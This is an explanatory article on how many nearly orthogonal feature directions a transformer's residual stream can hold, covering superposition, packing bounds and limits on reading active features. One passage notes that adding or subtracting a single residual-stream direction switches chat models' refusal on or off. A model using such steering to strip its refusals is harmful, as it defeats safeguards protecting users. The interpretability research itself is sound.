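# How many nearly orthogonal feature directions a transformer's residual stream can hold

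## The residual stream, feature directions and interference

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its width, d, is its number of coordinates (listed in model specifications as d_model). Widths range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

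Language models seem to distinguish far more properties of text than the residual stream has dimensions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares the thousands of dimensions in each layer with the millions of distinct concepts a network appears to represent. The most common explanation is that each property has its own direction in the residual stream and these directions overlap slightly. The number of properties that can be represented this way depends partly on geometry and partly on how many are present in the same token's vector.

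### How layers use the stream

The stream at each position starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word or fragment. Alternating attention and feed-forward layers then change it.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It takes a weighted average of these short vectors over the current and earlier positions, multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to width d, and adds it to the stream at the current position. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically 4d of them, and applies a nonlinear function to each of these "neurons". It then multiplies the list by a second matrix to bring it back to width d and adds the result to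 the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Addition also requires the width to stay the same throughout the network, because only vectors with the same number of coordinates can be added. In the original transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), every embedding and sub-layer output therefore had 512 coordinates.

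The design makes the stream a bottleneck. In a 50-layer model whose feed-forward layers each have four neurons for every coordinate of the stream, the first 25 layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and so do the last 25. At any one position, everything that passes from the first half to the second has to fit in d numbers. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected space in the stream to be in very high demand. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. If this is common, the set of features in the stream changes between layers, and counting the directions in use at one layer does not give the total for the whole network.

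Some recent models use hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams of width d at each position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on DeepSeek's large language models, describes this design, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes another language model with four streams. Each layer still receives a single input of width d, a weighted mix of the parallel streams, so limits on what fits in d dimensions still apply to each layer's input, though not to the combined streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models.

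### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "this sentence is a question". A more precise definition has proved difficult. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second, a property that people understand, would exclude properties that a network might detect before people do, such as a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

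*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to a text. This definition is enough for proving theorems about capacity, but it doesn't help determine how many features a real model has, because infinitely many such functions can be defined.

The linear representation hypothesis connects features to the stream. It holds that each feature has a feature direction, a unit vector of width d, and that the stream at a token is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the feature's value there:

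x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_N v_N

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is its value on this token, and N is the total number of features. On any one token most of the values are zero, and the k features with nonzero values are called active. The values can depend on the text in complicated, nonlinear ways, but the vector is a linear function of the values.

This is a hypothesis about trained models, and it does not follow from the architecture. It is easily confused with the linearity of the architecture itself, partly because Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 of the stream's "deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note written in response to such language, accepts that layers add vectors to the stream but argues that little follows from this. If a researcher adds a vector at one layer, later layers respond nonlinearly, so the resulting change in the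 stream at those layers is not simply the added vector. A sum of layer outputs also need not split into one direction per meaningful property.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly empirical. In the best-known example, from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". More recently, in work described by Levine, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream of several chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. Another argument for the hypothesis is that directions are convenient to compute with. A layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron in that layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but generally cannot otherwise.

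The hypothesis probably does not cover everything. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that models represent some quantities along curved surfaces and some concepts in several dimensions. It is still unclear how common these exceptions are.

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If a network represents N features in that space and N is greater than d, some feature directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition is plausible partly because the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with d, and partly because small networks learn it in training when their features are rarely active.

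Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, taken from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover the value of every feature to a stated accuracy. It is easy to pick more than d directions in a d-dimensional space, but they are of little use to later layers unless the values along them can still be recovered after they are mixed together.

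Superposition differs from polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated properties. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular axes, one per neuron, and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special status, because we could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, without changing the model's behavior. Interference depends on the angles between feature directions.

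### Overlap and interference

The overlap of two directions is their cosine similarity, which equals their dot product for unit vectors. Orthogonal directions have zero overlap. For a set of directions, ε is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them.

The simplest way to recover a feature's value is a linear readout, a dot product between the stream and a fixed vector. Take two features whose directions v₁ and v₂ overlap by 0.1, with both active at strength 1. The stream is x = v₁ + v₂. Reading the first feature along its own direction gives

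v₁ · x = v₁ · v₁ + v₁ · v₂ = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1

and by symmetry the second feature also reads as 1.1. The extra 0.1 is interference, the error that other active features cause in a readout. With an overlap of −0.1, both features would read as 0.9. Interference also affects features that are absent: if only the first feature is active, the second reads as 0.1 when its true value is zero. In general, the reading for feature i is its own value plus, for every other active feature j, the value a_j times the overlap of v_i and v_j. Inactive features contribute nothing, which is why superposition is cheaper when few features are active together.

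A readout vector can point in a different direction from the feature it reads. In the example, the dot product of (v₁ − 0.1v₂)/0.99 with the first feature's direction is exactly 1, and with the second's it is 0. Readouts can remove all interference for every feature only if the feature directions are linearly independent. At most d directions can be, so with more than d features, some interference remains whichever readouts one chooses.

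Interference is hard to judge from feature directions alone, because it also depends on the readouts. Low interference requires each readout to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, but Garg and colleagues prove that the feature directions need not be nearly orthogonal to one another. They start from a set of nearly orthogonal vectors, add one shared vector to every feature's vector, and add a different shared vector, nearly orthogonal to all the rest, to every readout. The features can then all point in almost the same direction while the readouts still work. The construction depends on long vectors, however. If feature vectors and readouts must both have length close to 1, accurate reading forces each readout towards its own feature's direction and different features towards orthogonality.

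### The typical overlap of random directions

Comparing an overlap with the typical overlap between random directions shows whether it is large. Suppose a coin flip sets each coordinate of two vectors to +1/√d or −1/√d, so that both vectors have length 1. Each product of matching coordinates is then +1/d or −1/d with equal probability. The overlap is the sum of d such independent products, so it has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d.

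The typical overlap is the same for directions drawn uniformly at random. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is favored over another, so each square averages 1/d and the typical size of the overlap is 1/√d.

The typical overlap is 0.044 at d = 512 and 0.0156 at d = 4,096, so two random directions in the wider stream are typically within about one degree of a right angle. Quadrupling the width halves the typical overlap. The overlap of 0.1 in the worked example would be more than six times the typical value in a stream 4,096 wide. The *largest* overlap in a big random set will be far above the typical value, because a million directions form about 500 billion pairs and some of those will fall far from the average.

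Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1 in a stream of width 4,096, where random overlaps have a typical size of 0.0156. Their contributions partly cancel, so the typical interference is √100 × 0.0156, or about 0.16. If all 100 contributions were of typical size and had the same sign, the interference would be 1.56, more than the value of the feature itself.

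### Estimating directions and defining capacity

Nobody knows a trained model's feature directions in advance, and much of the evidence about them comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations, such as its residual stream vectors, as sums of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. This set is called the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. The direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction when active is its decoder direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents small.

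*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the method draws on decades of work in sparse coding and that by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. Levine questions whether the dictionary contains the features the network actually uses or is just a convenient set of axes for describing the activations.

Discussions of the stream's "capacity" tend to mix up different questions. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that go by that name. One of the basic questions is how many directions fit into d dimensions if no two may overlap by more than ε. This question is purely geometric, so the answer doesn't depend on any model or data.

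How many of those features can be active at once and still be readable is a separate question. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by −0.5. If one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read as −0.5, and a decoder that replaces negative readings with zero recovers all three values exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. The number of readable features therefore depends on which combinations occur, the type of decoder and the acceptable error.

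A trained model may use far fewer features than its residual stream can hold, so the number has to be measured for each model. Counting the latents in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is not enough, even if there are millions, because researchers partly choose the dictionary's size. To show that the model uses a given direction, they have to intervene on it and check whether the model's behavior changes.

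## Theorems on how many directions fit at a given overlap

Finding how many directions fit at a given maximum overlap is a packing problem. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) studies it at the widths of actual language models and points out that these widths fall into a gap in the literature. Work on exact arrangements tends to stop at a few dozen dimensions, while the general theorems describe what happens as the dimension becomes very large. Exact answers are rare in between, so mathematicians mostly prove lower bounds, by constructing a set of directions, and upper bounds, by showing that no set can exceed a certain size.

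The number of directions that fit in d dimensions depends on how the maximum allowed overlap ε compares with 1/√d, the typical overlap of two random directions. If ε is well below 1/√d, the number can only be a small multiple of d. If ε is near 1/√d, it can reach the order of d². For any fixed ε, it grows exponentially with d once d is large enough that 1/√d is well below ε.

### Random directions

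The simplest way to get many nearly orthogonal directions is to pick them at random. The blog post *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* (Longest path search) works through the argument for positive overlaps. The argument changes only slightly when negative overlaps are included.

If coin flips set the coordinates to ±1/√d, the overlap of two vectors is S/d, where S is a sum of d independent terms, each +1 or −1. The proof bounds the chance that S exceeds dε by looking at exp(λS) for some positive number λ. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity exceeds a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Each of the d terms multiplies the mean of exp(λS) by (e^λ + e^−λ)/2, which is at most exp(λ²/2). Therefore

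P(overlap > ε) ≤ exp(dλ²/2 − dλε)

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = ε, where it equals exp(−dε²/2). Negative overlaps are just as likely as positive ones, so the absolute overlap exceeds ε with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2).

N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than ε is at most the sum of the chances for each pair, which is less than N² exp(−dε²/2). If N is at most exp(dε²/4), that sum is below 1, so at least one outcome of the coin flips gives a set with no overlap above ε. At least exp(dε²/4) directions therefore fit. Garg and colleagues base their guarantee for reading several active features on random sets of this kind.

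In a stream of width 4,096, the formula gives about 13 directions at ε = 0.05, 28,000 at ε = 0.1 and 6 × 10^17 at ε = 0.2. Doubling ε raises the number to the fourth power, and doubling the width squares it.

These numbers are lower bounds, and the true maximum can be far higher. Where the bound is 13, for example, at least 4,096 directions fit, because the 4,096 coordinate axes don't overlap at all.

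The formula's guarantee is low partly because it requires every pair in the random set to stay within the overlap limit. Among a million random directions at d = 4,096, only about 70 of the 500 billion pairs overlap by more than 0.1. Discarding one direction from each of those pairs leaves more than 999,900 directions that satisfy the limit, compared with the 28,000 that the formula guarantees.

Picking the vectors one at a time gives a better general formula. Each chosen vector rules out at most a fraction 2exp(−dε²/2) of all the vectors with coordinates ±1/√d, so the set can grow to at least ½exp(dε²/2) vectors before the choices run out. At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is about 390 million. In coding theory, this argument is called the Gilbert–Varshamov bound.

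### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Many explanations of superposition cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the claim that exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions fit. The lemma is about distances. Take any N points in a Euclidean space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and ½. The lemma guarantees a map f into a space of dimension d, with d no more than a constant times (log N)/ε², such that for every two points x and y

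(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

The usual proof uses a random linear map and a union over pairs, as in the argument for random directions.

Longest path search notes that it is not obvious how to get from this lemma to the packing statement. The lemma concerns given points in a large space, and packing concerns which vectors exist in a small one. However, we can derive a packing result by applying the lemma to the N coordinate axes of an N-dimensional space, together with the origin. Every axis vector has squared length 1, and every two are at squared distance 2. After the map, the squared lengths lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the squared distances between 2(1 − ε) and 2(1 + ε). The identity

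2 f(x)·f(y) = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(y)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

then keeps every dot product between −2ε and 2ε. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 gives N directions with overlaps of at most 2ε/(1 − ε). The number of directions again grows like exp(cdε²), but the constant c is worse than in the direct argument. Luisto finds that results such as this lemma tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions.

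### Overlaps below 1/√d

The basic ceiling is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. For any N unit vectors in d dimensions, with N greater than d,

ε² ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1))

The proof uses the N × N matrix G whose entry in row i and column j is v_i · v_j. The diagonal entries are 1, so they add up to N. Because the vectors are in d dimensions, G has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The eigenvalues also add up to N, since their sum equals the sum of the diagonal. If at most d numbers add up to N, their squares add up to at least N²/d, with equality when they are all N/d.

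The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries of G. The diagonal contributes N to that sum, and the other N(N − 1) entries contribute at most ε² each. So

N + N(N − 1)ε² ≥ N²/d

which rearranges to the Welch bound.

When ε is below 1/√d, solving for N gives N ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²). If ε is half of 1/√d, N is at most about 4d/3. A stream 4,096 wide can therefore hold fewer than 5,462 directions if no overlap may exceed 0.0078. Even if the limit is 0.011, the maximum is below 8,192, or twice the width. An overlap limit this strict rules out superposition on the scale of millions of features.

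A few more than d directions can fit with very little overlap. With d + 1 vectors, the best arrangement is a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a tetrahedron, centered at the origin. Every overlap is then −1/d, or about −0.00024 at d = 4,096. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* studies d + k vectors for a fixed k as d grows, and determines how small the largest overlap can be when k is 1, 2, 3, 7 or 23.

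The Welch bound never rises above 1/√d, however large N is. At d = 4,096, a million directions must have a largest overlap of at least 0.01559, and a billion must have at least 0.01562. Although the bound is informative for N up to a few times d, it is nearly useless for the millions of directions in large sparse autoencoder dictionaries.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves the same inequality for any set of linear readouts that each return exactly 1 for their own feature, so choosing different readouts does not avoid the limit. In this version, each readout's values on the other features replace the overlaps.

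A decoder can remove interference from negative overlaps by setting negative readings to zero, but few vectors fit without positive overlaps. Longest path search restates the known result that at most 2d vectors can have no positive overlaps, a limit that the coordinate axes and their opposites reach. The number of vectors can therefore grow exponentially with d only if some overlaps are positive. If every overlap must be −ε or lower, at most 1 + 1/ε vectors fit, regardless of the width. With −0.1, that is 11 vectors.

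### Tight frames

A set meets the Welch bound exactly only if the d nonzero eigenvalues of G are equal and all the overlaps have the same absolute value.

A set of unit vectors with equal eigenvalues is a tight frame. Its vectors cover the space evenly, in that the squared dot products of any unit vector u with all N vectors sum to N/d. Any tight frame has the lowest possible average squared overlap for its N and d, even if some of its individual overlaps are large. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane form a tight frame that also meets the Welch bound, which is 0.5 for N = 3 and d = 2.

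A low average overlap is weak evidence that a trained model has arranged its features better than chance, because random directions have nearly the same average. For N random directions in d dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/d, while the lowest possible value is (N − d)/(d(N − 1)), which approaches 1/d as N grows. Borobia and colleagues measured this using the best linear readout for each set instead of the feature directions. Seven random sets, with 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension, had average squared interference between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. Random sets are worse than the best arrangements mainly in their largest overlaps.

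### Overlaps near 1/√d

If the overlaps between all pairs of vectors in a set have the same absolute value, the vectors lie along equiangular lines. At most d(d + 1)/2 such lines fit in d dimensions.

The proof replaces each vector with the list of all products of two of its coordinates. The dot product of two such lists is the square of the original dot product. Because v_a v_b equals v_b v_a, the lists lie in a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, so the table of squared overlaps has rank at most d(d + 1)/2. For N equiangular lines, this table has 1 on the diagonal and ε² everywhere else, which gives it full rank N whenever ε is below 1. N therefore cannot exceed d(d + 1)/2.

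For a set that reaches the limit of d(d + 1)/2 directions, the Welch bound gives an overlap of exactly 1/√(d + 2). Examples are three lines in the plane and the six diagonals of an icosahedron in three dimensions. The only other known sets that reach the limit are in 7 and 23 dimensions. At d = 4,096 the limit is 8,390,656 directions.

Squaring the overlaps also gives a ceiling for sets whose overlaps are unequal. The Welch argument then applies with ε² in place of ε and d(d + 1)/2 in place of d. At ε = 1/√d this gives N ≤ (d + 1)², or about 16.8 million directions at d = 4,096. A sharper version of the argument lowers the ceiling to d(d + 2)/2.

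This last ceiling can be reached at some widths, including 4,096. Whenever d is a power of 4, a family of error-correcting codes that A. M. Kerdock published in 1972 yields d/2 + 1 orthonormal bases in which any two vectors from different bases overlap by exactly 1/√d in absolute value. At d = 4,096, this gives 2,049 bases of 4,096 vectors each, or 8,392,704 directions with no overlap above 1/64 (about 0.0156). This total equals the ceiling, d(d + 2)/2, so no larger set exists at this overlap.

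More than eight million directions can fit in a stream of width 4,096 with no pair overlapping by more than two random directions typically do. The random argument guarantees only one direction at the same width and overlap. Geometry alone does not rule out millions of features with very small overlaps, but nobody has shown that training produces arrangements this regular.

### Ceilings at larger overlaps

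For larger ε, the proof uses higher powers. Replace each vector by the list of all products of m of its coordinates. Each overlap is then raised to the power m, and the lists live in a space of dimension D = (d + m − 1)! / (m! (d − 1)!). Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, quote the resulting family of Welch bounds:

ε^(2m) ≥ (N/D − 1) / (N − 1)

Raising m makes the overlaps shrink quickly, but D grows, so the best m is a compromise.

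Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, uses the same idea for a more general result. Take any N × N table with 1 on the diagonal and entries of at most ε in absolute value elsewhere, where ε lies between 1/√N and ½. Its rank must be at least a constant times log N / (ε² log(1/ε)). The proof chooses m so that ε^m is about 1/√N, at which point the rank of the table of m-th powers must be at least about half its size. For directions in a stream of width d, the rank is at most d, so

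log N ≤ C d ε² log(1/ε)

for some constant C. The floor from random directions has the same form, except for the constant and the factor log(1/ε). The number of directions is therefore exponential in d for any fixed ε, and the dispute is over the exponent.

The constants are large at practical widths. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the best choice is m = 110, which gives an upper bound of about 10^220 directions.

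Kabatjanskii and Levenshtein had found a much better exponent in 1978, using a method called linear programming. It looks for a polynomial that is zero or negative at every allowed overlap and satisfies certain positivity conditions. Adding up the values of that polynomial over all pairs of vectors then limits how many vectors there can be. For small ε and large d, their bound is approximately

log N ≤ d ε² (½ log(2/ε) + ¼)

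with natural logarithms. At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 72, which corresponds to roughly 10^31 directions. This is only a guide to the scale, because the formula leaves out terms that become negligible only as d grows.

Terence Tao proves a weaker form of the Kabatjanskii–Levenshtein bound, which he calls a "cheap version". He writes the overlap as A/√d and uses the power trick to show that N is at most (Cd/A²)^(CA²) for some constant C. If A stays fixed as d grows, this bound grows as a power of d. As the overlap limit rises, the number of directions therefore goes from d² through higher powers of d before its growth becomes exponential.

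### Constructions from codes, and the optimality of the lemma

A construction from Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers use to correct errors in stored data, gives a higher lower bound than the random guarantee. It arranges the 4,096 coordinates in a 64-by-64 grid and labels both the columns and the rows with the elements of a finite field of size 64, a number system with its own addition and multiplication.

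Each polynomial p of degree less than t over this field gives one direction, a vector with 1/8 in row p(x) of each column x and 0 everywhere else. The vector has 64 nonzero coordinates, so its length is 1. Two of these vectors share a nonzero position only where their polynomials agree, and two different polynomials of degree less than t agree at no more than t − 1 points. The overlap is therefore at most (t − 1)/64, and there are 64^t directions.

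With t = 4, this gives 16.8 million directions with overlaps of at most 0.047. The random argument guarantees only about 10 directions at that limit. With t = 7, this gives 4.4 trillion directions with overlaps of at most 0.094.

When ε is small enough relative to N, Reed–Solomon codes pack N nearly orthogonal vectors into fewer dimensions than the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma needs. This is consistent with Larsen and Nelson's proof that the lemma's dimension is optimal up to a constant for nearly the full range of ε, because their theorem is about the hardest sets of points, and nearly orthogonal sets are not among them. The theorem therefore does not imply that at most exp(Cdε²) nearly orthogonal directions fit in d dimensions. Nelson's 2017 slides, also titled *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, describe the Reed–Solomon packing as a barrier for earlier proofs of optimality,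 which relied on nearly orthogonal points.

Larsen and Nelson therefore used different points. They took the coordinate axes and added many vectors, each the average of about 1/(256ε²) axes, rescaled to length 1. Each added vector has a dot product of 16ε with the axes in its group and 0 with the others. A map that preserves distances well enough must keep these two values distinguishable, so its output reveals which axes are in each group. There are too many possible groupings for points in a low-dimensional space to encode, so the dimension must be at least of order log(ε²N)/ε².

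In August 2026, *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) proved that a dimension of order log(2 + ε²N)/ε² is always enough, settling a conjecture of Larsen and Nelson. If the number of points or the original dimension gives a smaller value, that value is enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the key construction, using Jain's reformulation of the problem. The proof repeatedly halves the dimension, choosing each map to suit the points, and the total error stays small.

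Jain's theorem improves the general packing guarantee from exp(cdε²) to about exp(cdε²)/ε² directions once ε is a sufficiently large multiple of 1/√d. Near that threshold, the guarantee rises from a few directions to a number proportional to d, which is still far below the d² directions that Kerdock's codes reach at suitable widths.

### Figures for three model widths

The table applies the three floors to widths that Luisto lists for real models: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Mistral models, and 12,288 for GPT-3. For the Reed–Solomon entries, the grid has 27 columns at d = 768 and 109 at d = 12,288, and the leftover coordinates are zero. Each entry is a number of directions that is guaranteed to fit. Where all three entries are below d, the d coordinate axes give more directions.

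| Width d | Largest overlap ε | Random set, exp(dε²/4) | One at a time, ½exp(dε²/2) | Reed–Solomon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 729 |
| 768 | 0.1 | 6 | 23 | 19,683 |
| 768 | 0.2 | 2,200 | 2.3 million | 390 million |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 16.8 million |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 28,000 | 390 million | 4.4 × 10^12 |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 6 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 12,288 | 0.05 | 2,200 | 2.3 million | 1.7 × 10^12 |
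| 12,288 | 0.1 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| 12,288 | 0.2 | 2.3 × 10^53 | 2.7 × 10^106 | 6.7 × 10^44 |

The Reed–Solomon construction fits the most directions when ε is a small multiple of 1/√d, and picking vectors one at a time fits more at larger overlaps. At widths of 4,096 and above, tens of millions of directions fit with a maximum overlap of about 0.05. At a width of 768, a set of that size needs a larger overlap; the Reed–Solomon construction gives 14 million directions at 0.15.

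Training is unlikely to produce an algebraic code, so a random set is a more realistic comparison. The next table gives approximate overlaps for a million random directions. A direction's nearest neighbor is the other direction with which it has the largest absolute overlap.

| Width d | Typical overlap of a pair | Typical overlap with nearest neighbor | Largest overlap in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
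| 768 | 0.036 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.063 |

The last two columns are higher because each shows the largest of many overlaps. With N directions, a direction's overlap with its nearest neighbor is roughly √(2 log N / d), and the largest overlap between any two directions is roughly √2 times that. Both formulas give slightly higher values than the table.

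The largest overlap rises slowly as the set grows, because it depends on N only through the square root of log N. At d = 4,096, the largest overlap would be about 0.11 among a million random directions and 0.14 among a billion. In a learned dictionary of a million directions at this width, a nearest-neighbor overlap of 0.08 would be no more than expected by chance, while one of 0.5 would suggest related features or some other structure in the model.

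## Theorems on how many active features can be read back

Packing theorems limit the overlap between any two directions, but the error in reading a feature is a sum over all the other active features. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold a million directions with no overlap much above 0.11, but if 200 of those features are active on one token, thousands of absent features will look active. The number of active features therefore has its own limit, far below the limit on total features. That limit depends on whether readings must be right for nearly all combinations of active features or for every possible one, and on whether the decoder takes one dot product per feature or uses a more complex method.

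### How interference adds up

Suppose the feature directions are random and k features are active at strength 1. If feature i is absent, its reading is the sum of its overlaps with the k active features. Each overlap has mean zero and variance 1/d, and the overlaps are independent of one another, so their variances add:

variance of the interference = k/d

If feature i is active, only the other k − 1 active features interfere, and the variance is (k − 1)/d. Each further active feature adds 1/d to the variance, which does not depend on the total number of features.

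When strengths differ, the variance is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d. One feature at strength 10 therefore interferes as much as 100 features at strength 1. In a stream of width 4,096, that one feature shifts the reading of each of the others by about 0.16.

A feature that fires at strength 1 with probability p adds p/d to the average variance. If a model learned a million new features that each fire at this strength on one token in a million, the average variance would rise by only 1/d, the same as adding one active feature per token.

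### The limit for typical combinations

The simplest way to decide whether a feature is active is to compare its reading with ½. This fails if interference raises an inactive feature's reading above ½ or lowers an active feature's reading below ½.

The exponential argument for single overlaps also works for sums of them. If coin flips set the coordinates to ±1/√d, the interference on a feature is a sum of kd independent terms of ±1/d, where a single overlap has only d. The same steps then give

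P(interference > t) ≤ exp(−dt²/(2k))

For t = ½ the right-hand side is exp(−d/(8k)). With N features to read, the expected number of wrong readings is at most N exp(−d/(8k)), which is no more than 1 if

k ≤ d/(8 ln N)

At d = 4,096, the limit is about 37 active features when there are 1 million features in total and about 30 when there are 34 million. Squaring the total, from a million to a trillion, only halves the limit, but doubling the number of active features requires doubling the width.

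The table gives the expected number of absent features per token that read above ½, for cases on either side of the limit at d = 4,096. The calculation assumes that the interference is normally distributed.

| Active features k | Typical interference √(k/d) | False positives, N = 1 million | False positives, N = 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| 37 | 0.095 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
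| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 23,000 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 400,000 |

Going from 37 to 50 active features multiplies the false positives by about 40, a larger increase than from having 34 times as many features in total. Missed features are much rarer because only the k active features can be missed. Even with 100 active features, the expected number of misses is below 0.1 per token.

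Because of this imbalance, ½ is not the best threshold. With 50 active features out of a million, raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the expected false positives from 3 to 0.03, while the expected misses stay below 0.01. Using the best threshold for each k raises the limit from 37 to roughly 60. Training can set such a threshold through a neuron's bias, a constant added to the dot product.

The limit on active features also depends on how many readings must be correct. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many linear readouts as neurons. A feed-forward layer with 16,384 neurons therefore takes 16,384 readings of the stream, far fewer than a million. If only those had to be correct, the limit at a threshold of ½ would be about 53 active features.

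Reading how strongly features are active is much harder than telling whether they are active. For an allowed error t, the limit becomes k ≤ dt²/(2 ln N). If all million readings must be within 0.1 of the true values, a stream 4,096 wide can have only one active feature. The limit is this low because it applies to the largest of the million errors; the typical error is just under 0.1 even with 37 active features.

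Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves the corresponding theorem for directions drawn uniformly at random and any strengths between −1 and 1. All N readings are within t of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/t²) ln(2N/δ)

With t = ½, δ = 1% and a million features, this guarantees 26 active features at d = 4,096. The theorem can also account for random noise in the stream, which uses up part of the permitted error. Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 total features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. As failures became rarer, the normal approximation came close to the measured failure rate.

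Similar results predate the work on language models. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) analyzes a rule that selects the k directions with the largest dot products with the observed vector. When the strengths are equal and there is no noise, a d slightly above 8k ln(N − k) is enough, which has the same factor of 8. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) studies when a computer can recover a set of items from the sum of their high-dimensional vectors, and Vompa notes that its results also scale with k log N.

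### An estimate with the right formula and the wrong derivation

Interpretability researchers have also reached d/(8 ln N) by a faulty argument. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post about embedding many small circuits in one network, takes its storage limit from an earlier estimate. When each circuit holds a single number, the limit is about exp(d/(8k)) features, which is k = d/(8 ln N) solved for N.

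The typical overlap between two feature directions is 1/√d. Multiplying this by √k gives a typical interference of √(k/d) from k active features, which is below 1 whenever k is below d, regardless of N. The earlier estimate also required interference to be below 1, but it mistakenly used √(8 ln N/d) as the typical overlap. That value comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and describes the largest overlaps in a set.

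If all N readings must be right, the limit on k again depends on ln N, because the largest of N random errors is about √(2 ln N) times the typical one. Keeping that largest error below ½ gives k ≤ d/(8 ln N), the same as the earlier estimate. That estimate used an overlap that was too large but also a looser error limit, and the two differences cancel.

The formula's limit applies to random directions, and some other arrangements can exceed it. For 100 features in 100 dimensions, the formula allows fewer than 3 to be active, but if the directions are orthogonal, all 100 can be active without interference.

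### Why linear readouts do badly on average error

A readout can pass the threshold test and still have a large mean squared error. With 37 of a million features active at d = 4,096, the reading for each absent feature is roughly ±0.1. The squared errors add up to about 9,000 over the million features, while the squared strengths of the active features add up to 37. A threshold removes nearly all of this error by setting small readings to zero.

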